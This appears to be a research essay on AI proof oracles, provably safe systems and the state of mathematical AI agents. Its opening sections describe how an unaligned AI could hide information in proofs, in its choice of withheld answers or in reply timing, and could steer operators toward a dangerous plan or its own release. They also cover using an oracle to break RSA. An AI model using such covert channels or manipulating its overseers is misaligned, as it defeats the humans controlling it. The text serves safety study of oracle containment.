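A valid proof has room for hidden content because its writer can choose the names of variables, the order of independent steps and which intermediate results to use. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possibilities. A 100-kilobyte proof contains 800,000 bits, enough in principle to select one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The real capacity is smaller, because most files of that size don't prove the theorem. But with one free either-or choice per line, a proof as long as that of the Riemann hypothesis would have room for about two megabytes of hidden content.

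For a provability oracle, 20 bits is an upper limit, because the AI can't make the verifier output 1 without a valid proof. It can only choose whether to withhold proofs it has. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes this withholding as a potentially fatal problem, because an AI could steer people towards a dangerous plan by leaving some of their questions unanswered. The post suggests that people could fix their sequence of questions in advance, or stop using an AI they suspect of holding back. The AI could also send information through the timing of its replies. If a reply could arrive in any of 1,024 distinguishable seconds, the choice of second would carry another ten bits. The operators can prevent this by always releasing answers at a set time.

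The post also describes how to get a whole solution from the AI while leaving it almost no choice of which one to give. The user asks for the shortest solution and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order, so only one answer is correct. The user can recover it by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution shorter than 500 bits exists, or whether one begins with a particular string. A "yes" is easy to confirm, because the AI can show the verifier a solution. For a "no", the post uses interactive proofs, in which the verifier puts random challenges to the AI until the chance of being fooled is tiny. The author didn't know how much extra computation this would take.

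Such an oracle could return designs for hardware or software, which would be much more useful than a single verdict on a theorem. It is also more open to misuse, and the post lists breaking cryptographic systems among its obvious applications. To break a 2,048-bit RSA key, a user could ask whether the public number has a prime factor below some value, and halve the remaining range with each answer. About a thousand answers would reveal the smaller prime. Arithmetic determines every answer, so the AI can't hide a message in them, but the user can still break the key. The restrictions that protect users from the AI do much less to stop users from harming other people.

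Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke tried to remove the AI's reason for sending a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case: an arbitrarily intelligent system that wants reward and knows of some answer that would lead people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only on rare occasions when its answer is hidden from everyone and an automatic system grades it. Its reward is

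R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when there are readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

A test of this design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a forecast changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, as the design intends. In mathematics, publishing an answer can't make it wrong, because a theorem is true whether or not anyone reads the proof. A proof checker could also do the grading. But the design works only if training produces a system that cares only about this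 reward, whereas the one-bit verifier limits the AI whatever its goals are.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. Suppose messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. Asking two oracles for five bits each is risky if nobody can grade the first half until the second arrives, because together the oracles could deliver a dangerous ten-bit message. Splitting an answer this way is safe only if people can check each part before asking for the next. They can do this for questions about theorems, but not for many questions about business or policy.

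### Proofs about the physical world

A more ambitious idea is to use proofs to control what AI systems and machines do. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove something false, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They would let AI write programs and safety proofs, but not the proof checker. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof that the action met a specification set by humans. The synthesiser would then stop a terrorist group from making an AI-designed virus, if the group hadn't already been stopped at an earlier step.

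This would fill the gap in the factoring example, because the machine would have to prove that an action was safe, not just that an answer was correct. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing else can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of the axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem is about formal models, and a real attack can use something the model leaves out. Their own list of unsolved problems includes such an attack, in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges slightly each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a backdoor. They also call for trustworthy sensors and for proofs that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering.

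In 2023, they thought that the hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since made both much easier, so the remaining hard step is writing the specification, which they wanted humans to control with AI assistance. Even one they considered quite easy, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, would allow a thief to log in with a stolen password. Specifying which DNA sequences are safe for humans is far harder, because it requires a formal account of what the resulting molecules do in the body.

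*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, another forum post, proposes 20 uses for a godlike theorem prover, including a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest, and a nanobot that turns a limited amount of matter into diamond. Several commenters raised the same difficulty, that most of these uses can't easily be written as theorems. One said that people had spent years trying to specify a related diamond-making problem, and that an AI able to do it would be more than a theorem prover. The author conceded that only two or three of the 20 were practical with the systems likely to exist before superintelligence.

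These comments are brief and undeveloped, but they identify a serious problem for the proof-only system. Specifying what is safe in the physical world requires knowledge of that world and of people, which the system lacks by design. Humans can supply that knowledge slowly and with mistakes, or turn to an AI with much broader training.

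## Are today's strongest mathematical AIs narrow?

Most of today's strongest mathematical AIs are not narrow. In 2024 the leading ones were specialised provers that could do little except write formal proofs. By late 2026 general-purpose models had produced the most famous results, usually as teams of agents with access to tools. Specialised provers still match or beat them on some tests, but at least some of the best provers are built from general-purpose models.

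### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero searched for good moves in chess and Go. At each step, a neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current hypotheses and goals, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need. The program tries the tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that seem closest to a finished proof. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, one tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the main idea in a classic proof that there are infinitely many primes.

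Some tactics split a goal into parts, and AlphaProof then has to prove every part. Its score depends only on the part with the longest proof, so two parts that need 3 and 10 more tactics lower its score by 10 points, not 13. This rewards it for dividing problems into parts of similar difficulty.

After pretraining on code and mathematics, the network trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then trained by trying to solve its 80 million formal problems for about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, until it could solve the original. Of past Olympiad problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of chip time per problem, and 58.3% with the extra training, which used about 500 TPU-days per problem.

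AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini, but DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry data, so it didn't inherit what Gemini had learned from text. The system could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after training for two to three days on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International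 Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

### General-purpose models reach gold

A year later, DeepMind used a version of Gemini with a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of thought in parallel and combines them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5 hours contestants get for each session. It solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score without tools or internet access.

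DeepMind did give Gemini some specialised help, in the form of extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, and some hints about Olympiad questions. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. But DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said Deep Think could get the same gold-medal score without the Olympiad material. If so, the improvement came mostly from better reasoning and more time to think, rather than preparation for this contest.

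OpenAI deliberately avoided specialised methods. Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the team succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem. Wei's colleague Noam Brown, who had spent years on AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that AI was now improving too quickly for him to want to spend years on another system that could do only one task. The team also chose ordinary language over Lean because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalise.

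These are reasons to want a general system, but they don't show that a specialised one would have scored lower. Brown himself said that narrow AI can "obviously far surpass general purpose AI in certain domains".

Deep Think's ability also extended beyond mathematics. In September 2025, another advanced version reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest. Breuer (2025) notes in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved one problem that no university team could.

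### The Navier–Stokes run

In the same podcast, Wei called the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, "still very far away". OpenAI solved one of them just over a year later.

The problem is whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. As it shrinks, its speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite.

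OpenAI began training the model behind this result on August 28, 2026, and considers it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, its researchers set the model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Nobody knew whether the fluid always stays smooth, so the researchers asked some groups to prove that it does and others that it doesn't.

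The researchers also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found that these can break down too. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model with more training.

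A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

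The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. He says OpenAI did not answer when he pressed it on whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not seen their work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models.

The agents found the argument, but people played a large part in directing the search. They chose the problems, recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising one, and arranged for groups to share ideas.

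### Other teams of agents

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem started from a proof that humans had published, so the main difficulty was the size of the job. Dozens of agents worked on it, all running a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

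The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can use the tree to find a theorem that needs proving, without having to remember the whole project. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps other agents find and reuse it. The final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of the Navier–Stokes total. Peng guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents which parts to do first.

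The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, runs to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a Lean version in 24 days. Axiom specialises in mathematics, but it builds its main system, Axiom Prover, on broadly pretrained foundation models. It then trains them further with reinforcement learning on Lean, as ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) explains.

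A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the system ran a non-public Anthropic model.

### How narrow each system is

The table compares the systems on training data, reward and permitted actions. Developers have published little about how they rewarded the newest models.

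| System | Training data | Reward | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Narrow: artificial geometry data | Narrow: learns from geometry proofs | Narrow: adds to figures and deduces facts |
| AlphaProof | Fairly narrow: code and mathematics | Narrow: short proofs that Lean accepts | Narrow: Lean tactics |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Broad, with extra mathematics | Broad, with extra theorem proving | Narrow during the contest: writes text |
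| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | Broad | Broad: general reasoning tasks | Narrow during the contest: writes text |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Broad, details not public | Not public | Fairly broad: run code, read stored web pages, message each other |
| Anthropic's Fermat agents | Broad, details not public | Not public | Fairly broad: write code and share a project |
| Axiom Prover | Broad, then Lean | Narrow in the last stage: Lean proofs | Breaks down goals and proves them in Lean |
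| Physical Superintelligence's system | Broad, details not public | Not public | Not public |

Only the two 2024 systems are narrow throughout, and even they needed help from Gemini and human experts to compete in the Olympiad. The narrowest feature of the later systems is often the set of actions they are allowed to take, which is also the easiest feature to change.

The fourth sense of "narrow" concerns consequences, and all eight systems look narrow in this sense so far. Contest solutions and formal versions of known theorems give people little to misuse. The Navier–Stokes proof describes unlimited speeds, which real fluids can't reach, and the Aaronson–Ambainis result concerns the limits of quantum computers. But this is due more to the problems people chose than to the systems, since general-purpose models also found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

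### Why general-purpose models took the lead

Broad pretraining allows a model to work on mathematics as people write it. DeepMind needed experts to translate the 2024 Olympiad problems, while the 2025 models worked from the original text. This matters more in research, where the right definitions may not exist yet. Hubert and colleagues point out that AlphaProof's successes were in competition mathematics, which uses a fixed stock of concepts, and that research also requires building new theory. Anthropic's Fermat agents had to define concepts missing from Lean's library before they could prove anything about them. Training on textbooks and research papers gives a model an advantage in this kind of work.

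Breadth didn't remove every weakness. Neither general-purpose model solved the sixth problem in 2025, which was in combinatorics. AlphaProof, even with its extra training, solved only 20.3% of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Wei thought that combinatorics problems often need a leap of insight, while models are better at taking many small steps.

General-purpose models also gain a lot from tools. *Ax-Prover* (2025) connects existing frontier models to Lean instead of training a new prover. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on NuminaMath-LEAN (total)* lists it at 51% on a collection of competition problems, ahead of the specialised provers Kimina (31%) and DeepSeek-Prover (28%). Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 5%. Ax-Prover relies on models of this kind, so tools probably explain much of the difference between its score and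 Sonnet's.

The Fermat project is the best evidence that coordination matters, because Claude agents had failed at the same task before they used Prove2Me. It wasn't a controlled experiment, but agent teams have also worked well outside mathematics. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

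Coordination is also what makes these systems least like a contained prover. Agents that divide up a project, keep track of its state and build on each other's work are doing agentic planning, even if the final product is a theorem. The models had general training from the start, so we can't tell from their success whether they would have learned to plan from training on mathematics alone.

### Does narrowness make a system weaker?

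The best specialised provers are strong evidence that specialisation still works. In December 2025, Axiom Prover scored a perfect 120 on the Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates in North America. According to ZenML, the best human scored 110 and the best language model working in ordinary language scored 103. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports results for two other systems built for Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. DeepMind has continued its own specialised work with AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Engineer News (2026).

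Specialised systems also lead the public leaderboard for hard problems in Lean. Seed Prover led in June 2026 with 45 problems solved, and by November Axiom Prover led with 264. Axiom's solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. But the ranking favours specialised systems because the organisers look for problems that are difficult for public frontier models, as Lean's *Problems* explains. The selection also disadvantages Harmonic's specialised prover, Aristotle, because the organisers usually drop a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. Outside teams also submit their own solutions, so the ranking doesn't compare systems with equal resources.

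ProofBench comes closer to a direct comparison. It has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and Epoch AI says each model can search Lean's library and run code for up to 40 turns per problem. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, three general-purpose Claude models and a dedicated system, AlephProver, all scored 100%. The test is now too easy to show which is strongest, but the systems differed in cost and speed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $0.56 and about six minutes per problem, while AlephProver averaged $9.35 and more than 18 minutes.

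So specialising a model for Lean doesn't seem to make it worse at mathematics. Training it only on mathematics might, but these results can't settle that, because a prover like Axiom's is trained on general material before it is specialised. This specialisation helps Axiom's customers but removes little of the broad knowledge that proposals such as STEM AI try to keep out.

The history doesn't settle the question either, because the developers changed several things at once. AlphaProof had a small network and worked one tactic at a time. The Navier–Stokes agents had a much newer model, tools, thousands of collaborators and a budget of millions of dollars. No published prover has learned only formal mathematics on a similar scale. A fair test would train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on formal mathematics alone and the other on both formal mathematics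 and general text, and give them the same tools and coordination software. The narrow model would probably do well on problems that use existing definitions and fall behind on projects that need new ones, but nobody has shown how far behind.

Companies have little commercial reason to pay for that test. A general-purpose model can also write software and answer customers' questions, and on ProofBench one proved theorems for less than a tenth of AlephProver's price. Even if a narrow prover could be as good at mathematics, a developer would need some other reason to build it, such as safety.

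## Does training on mathematics teach a model to plan and act elsewhere?

Training on mathematics can make a language model noticeably better at answering science questions. There is much less evidence that it teaches a model to act, for example by fixing software or finding objects in a simulated house. Every model tested had also already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so we can't infer directly from the results what a system trained only on proofs would learn.

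### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models with the models they were built from. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning such as science and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

The training method seemed to matter more than the size of the model. Some developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct solutions, and others had used imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions that people or a stronger model wrote. Huan and colleagues compare 15 models before and after training. Average scores on the tasks that need little reasoning fell for all nine models that learned by imitation and rose for five of the six that learned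 by reinforcement.

These models had different starting points, and some had also trained on other subjects. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained but not yet taught to answer users. They trained three copies on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for each correct final answer. The other two imitated correct solutions from a larger Qwen model, one copy using solutions with long written-out reasoning and the other using solutions without it.

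| Benchmark (% correct) | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
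| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on every benchmark, including three that needed little reasoning. The copies that learned by imitation also got better at science, but they got worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. When the researchers asked for a short resignation email, an imitation-trained model got stuck in more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive reasoning about the request. The imitation runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) 50 times as high as the reinforcement learning runs, which may explain some of the damage.

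### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. For each benchmark, they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the original score. They average these gains within each group of benchmarks, then divide by the average gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 would mean the model improved as much elsewhere as it did in mathematics, in relative terms. A negative index means it got worse elsewhere.

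For the copy trained with reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four other reasoning benchmarks were 0.35 in science, 0.37 in programming, 5.11 in planning and 0.07 in medicine. They average 1.48, or about 84% of the average gain in mathematics (1.76), but the published index is 79.6. The same table gives 60.0 as the average of four scores that average 51.0, so it probably contains a few copying errors.

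Planning contributes most of the total, which is a more serious problem. The planning score started at only 10.7, and a low starting score can make a relative gain very large. Without that benchmark, the index falls to 15.

| Training | Published index | Recalculated from the scores | Recalculated without planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
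| Imitation, short reasoning | 741.5 | 741.5 | −25 |

The index of 741.5 is misleading because this copy barely improved at mathematics, so the formula divides its large planning gain by a very small number. The index for tasks that need little reasoning can also mislead. It is 29.3 for reinforcement learning, but falls to about 5 if one benchmark is excluded. That benchmark consists of questions about conversations, and the score on it rose from 10.0 to 28.2.

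An index of 15 is still positive, and it reflects meaningful gains in science and programming. But the claim that training on mathematics also improved planning depends on a single benchmark.

### Planning skill or answer format?

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) draws its planning questions from 13 small worlds with exact rules, such as a ferry that carries cars or friends who swap belongings. The questions ask, for example, which swaps are possible now, what will be true after an action, whether a sequence of actions reaches a goal, and which steps in a plan are unnecessary. Planning software works out the correct answers.

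Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, which usually have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. Qwen3-14B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B, both without instruction training, scored 10.7 and 0.3. A model can score this far below chance if it often fails to give its answer in a form that the scoring software recognises. Practice on almost any problems with a fixed answer format might correct this without improving the model's planning.

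The imitation results support the same conclusion. The copy trained on short solutions raised its average mathematics score only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet it had the highest planning score of the three. If better mathematics caused the gain in planning, this copy should have gained the least in planning.

A fairer test would start with models that already know how to answer such questions. The audit includes seven reasoning models built from instruction-trained ones. Their planning scores changed by between −20.8 and +11.1 points, with a median gain of 3.5. All seven learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning may improve planning more. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which learned by reinforcement, scored 86.1, while an instruction-trained model of the same size and family scored 72.1. Answer format alone can't easily explain that 14-point difference.

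So most of the jump from 10.7 to 65.4 probably came from learning how to answer, though planning may also have improved modestly. Even a real improvement on this benchmark would be limited evidence about agents, because the model only answers questions about plans and never carries one out.

### From answering questions to taking actions

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment with the same Qwen model, teaching it to follow instructions before the mathematics began and then measuring what the mathematics added. They first trained it on ordinary instructions, conversations and 165,000 examples of calling software functions, deliberately leaving out practice in reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on 42,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. During this stage, the model could write Python code, read the result and try again, for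 up to 15 rounds per problem.

Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3% to 80.6%. The team also tested other skills before and after the mathematics stage:

| Test | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.1 | 60.9 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 86.6 |

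The science gain of 18.8 points is close to the 15.1 points that Huan and colleagues found, and it is more convincing because this model had already learned to follow instructions. But the model could also run Python during the science test, so some of the gain may come from better use of code.

The function-calling result is more relevant to whether a mathematical AI would become an agent. Throughout its mathematics training, the model acted in a small environment, writing programs and responding to error messages. It made fewer coding mistakes as training went on, but its score on a general test of tool use fell slightly. Shang and colleagues describe the final model as generalising strongly to tool use because it beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on this test. But the model had learned that skill from the earlier function-call examples, and the mathematics training added no measurable improvement.

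*M2A* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding kind of action. It used SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to explore and edit code to fix real bugs reported in software projects. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 examples of agents doing such work, and it fixed 44.0% of the bugs. They trained another copy on a mixture of 60,000 agent and mathematics examples. That copy wrote more reasoning at each step but took fewer steps, 150 on average compared with 175, and fixed 41.1% of the bugs.

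A third model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but the team gave it no agent training. It fixed only 0.2% of the bugs. It wrote about seven times as much reasoning per step as the agent did and stopped after an average of nine steps. This model's training wasn't limited to mathematics, so its failure shows more generally that a model can solve self-contained problems well and still be almost useless as an agent.

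The reasoning model did have something useful to contribute, however. Wang and colleagues calculated how its training had changed the original network and added part of that change to the agent. Simply adding the whole change made the agent think longer and act half as often, although it fixed slightly more bugs, 47.6%. So they looked for the internal states that occur when the agent switches between thinking and acting, and removed any part of the change that would affect them. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those states, and ΔW is the change in one layer of the network, they replaced it with

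ΔW(I − QQᵀ).

For any protected state h, (I − QQᵀ)h is zero, so the addition has no effect there. After the researchers further adjusted how much they added in each layer, the merged agent fixed 51.2% of the bugs. It searched more before its first edit and made fewer edits overall.

This is evidence that reasoning ability can improve an agent's planning once the agent knows how to act. It also suggests that reasoning ability and the habit of acting are partly separate inside these networks. A developer who trains only on mathematics may therefore get a poor agent, but somebody else could later combine that model's reasoning with an agent's habits without further training.

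### Planning a whole solution and choosing the next step

Mathematics requires planning, and researchers can test a model's planning in at least two ways. They can ask the model for a complete plan before any work begins, or show it a half-finished solution and ask what to do next. The second test is closer to what an agent does, because the right step depends on what has already happened.

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with both kinds of question in *From Atomic to Agentic*. In one example, a solver has already factored an equation into two parts whose product is zero. The sensible next step is to examine each part separately, but several models expanded the expression again or jumped to a final answer.

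GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 for complete plans but 41.0 for next steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 and 49.4. Of the 11 models in the text-only test, six scored lower for next steps and five scored higher, a more mixed result than the researchers' conclusion that nearly all models are much worse at planning as they go. The two scores also measure different things, because another language model judged the complete plans, while the next-step score depends on how closely an answer matches one reference solution. A different but equally good step could therefore lose marks.

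The models that specialise in mathematics did badly on both complete plans and next steps. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 11.2 and 30.2, and DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 13.6 and 29.5. Kuang and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may weaken planning. Format is again part of the explanation, at least for the Qwen model. It solved 85.9% of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark but scored only 6.0% on this benchmark's calculation questions, and an inability to calculate can hardly explain that gap. DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 83.1% on the calculation questions, so format is less likely to explain its poor planning scores.

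Success at mathematics was generally a poor guide to next-step planning. Llama 4 Maverick solved 15.9% of the AIME 2025 problems and scored 46.1 for next steps, while GPT-5.2 solved 99% and scored 41.0. These models are older than the ones that proved the Navier–Stokes result in large agent teams, so their scores don't show the limit of what current systems can do. But they show that a model can become excellent at finding answers without improving as much at this kind of planning, at least as this benchmark measures it.

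### Choosing advice for an agent

*InsightEmb* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of transfer from mathematics to action. It used mathematics to train a retriever, a model that picks a useful piece of text from a collection. The retriever doesn't act itself, but gives an agent one piece of advice, based on earlier attempts, at each step of a task.

An ordinary retriever looks for advice on the same topic as the task. If the task is to put a hot potato in the fridge, it may offer advice about heating food before the agent has found the potato. Chung and colleagues wanted a retriever that would recognise the current obstacle and suggest searching first. They thought mathematics could teach this, because a solver also has to recognise which general rule would help at each step. The chance of drawing at least one red ball, for example, is easier to find by first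 calculating the chance of drawing none.

The retriever was trained on about 15,000 examples built from mathematics problems. A rule counted as useful for a problem if adding it to the question made a language model more likely to find the solution. The retriever learned to turn problems and rules into lists of numbers, so that each problem's list was close to the lists for the rules that helped with it.

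They then tested it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent, an unmodified Qwen3-8B, completed 52.9% of the tasks without advice, 54.3% with advice from the original retriever and 60.7% with advice from the one trained on mathematics. Another retriever, trained on a larger set of examples from ALFWorld, reached 57.9%. The mathematics-trained retriever also beat the original one in simulations of online shopping and science experiments.

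The improvement in the household tasks is encouraging but small. The percentages fit a test of 140 games, in which case the agent won nine more games with better retrieval. None of the agent's ability to act came from the training on mathematics. Only the ability to match a situation to a relevant rule transferred, which is a useful part of planning.

If mathematics and action share some skills, training on action should also help with mathematics. Chung and colleagues found that the retriever trained on household tasks got slightly better at choosing rules for mathematics problems. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-8B pairs of possible actions in household tasks, one from an expert and one from the model itself, and rewarded it for choosing the expert's. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 51.5% to 53.4%, and it had the highest average score on MATH-500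 of the models they compared. A copy trained to imitate the expert's actions fell to 44.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The gains are only a point or two, but they fit the mathematics experiments, where rewarding good choices preserved general ability better than copying did.

### Did mathematics create the ability or bring it out?

All these models had learned from human text before the experiments began, and that text would have included recipes, repair manuals, detective stories, project plans and programming guides. A model could learn a good deal about planning from this and still fail to use it in a test, because pretraining rewards it for continuing text, not for solving the user's problem. A few weeks of training on mathematics could then bring out abilities the model already had, by teaching it to work through problems carefully and check its answers.

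The results fit this explanation quite well. Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. On one mathematics benchmark, the change after reinforcement learning was less than a quarter of the change after imitation from short solutions. They also compared how the trained and original models ranked the tokens in a solution to a single word problem. Reinforcement learning changed the rank of only 15 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "now" and "define", compared with 390 after imitation. Because reinforcement learning changed so little, it was probably making existing reasoning more likely to appear.

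Shang and colleagues reached a similar view after their model stopped improving at 510 training steps and its performance collapsed with further training. Allowing longer answers or more rounds with Python didn't help. They suspect that their method can't reliably extend a model's reasoning beyond what it learned in pretraining. This is a hypothesis about one small model, and reinforcement learning may still combine old skills into new ones. But the hypothesis would explain how one week of training could have such a large effect.

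Nearly all the evidence also comes from one family of models. Both main experiments with mathematics-only training started from Qwen3-14B-Base, so their agreement about science questions may partly reflect that model's pretraining.

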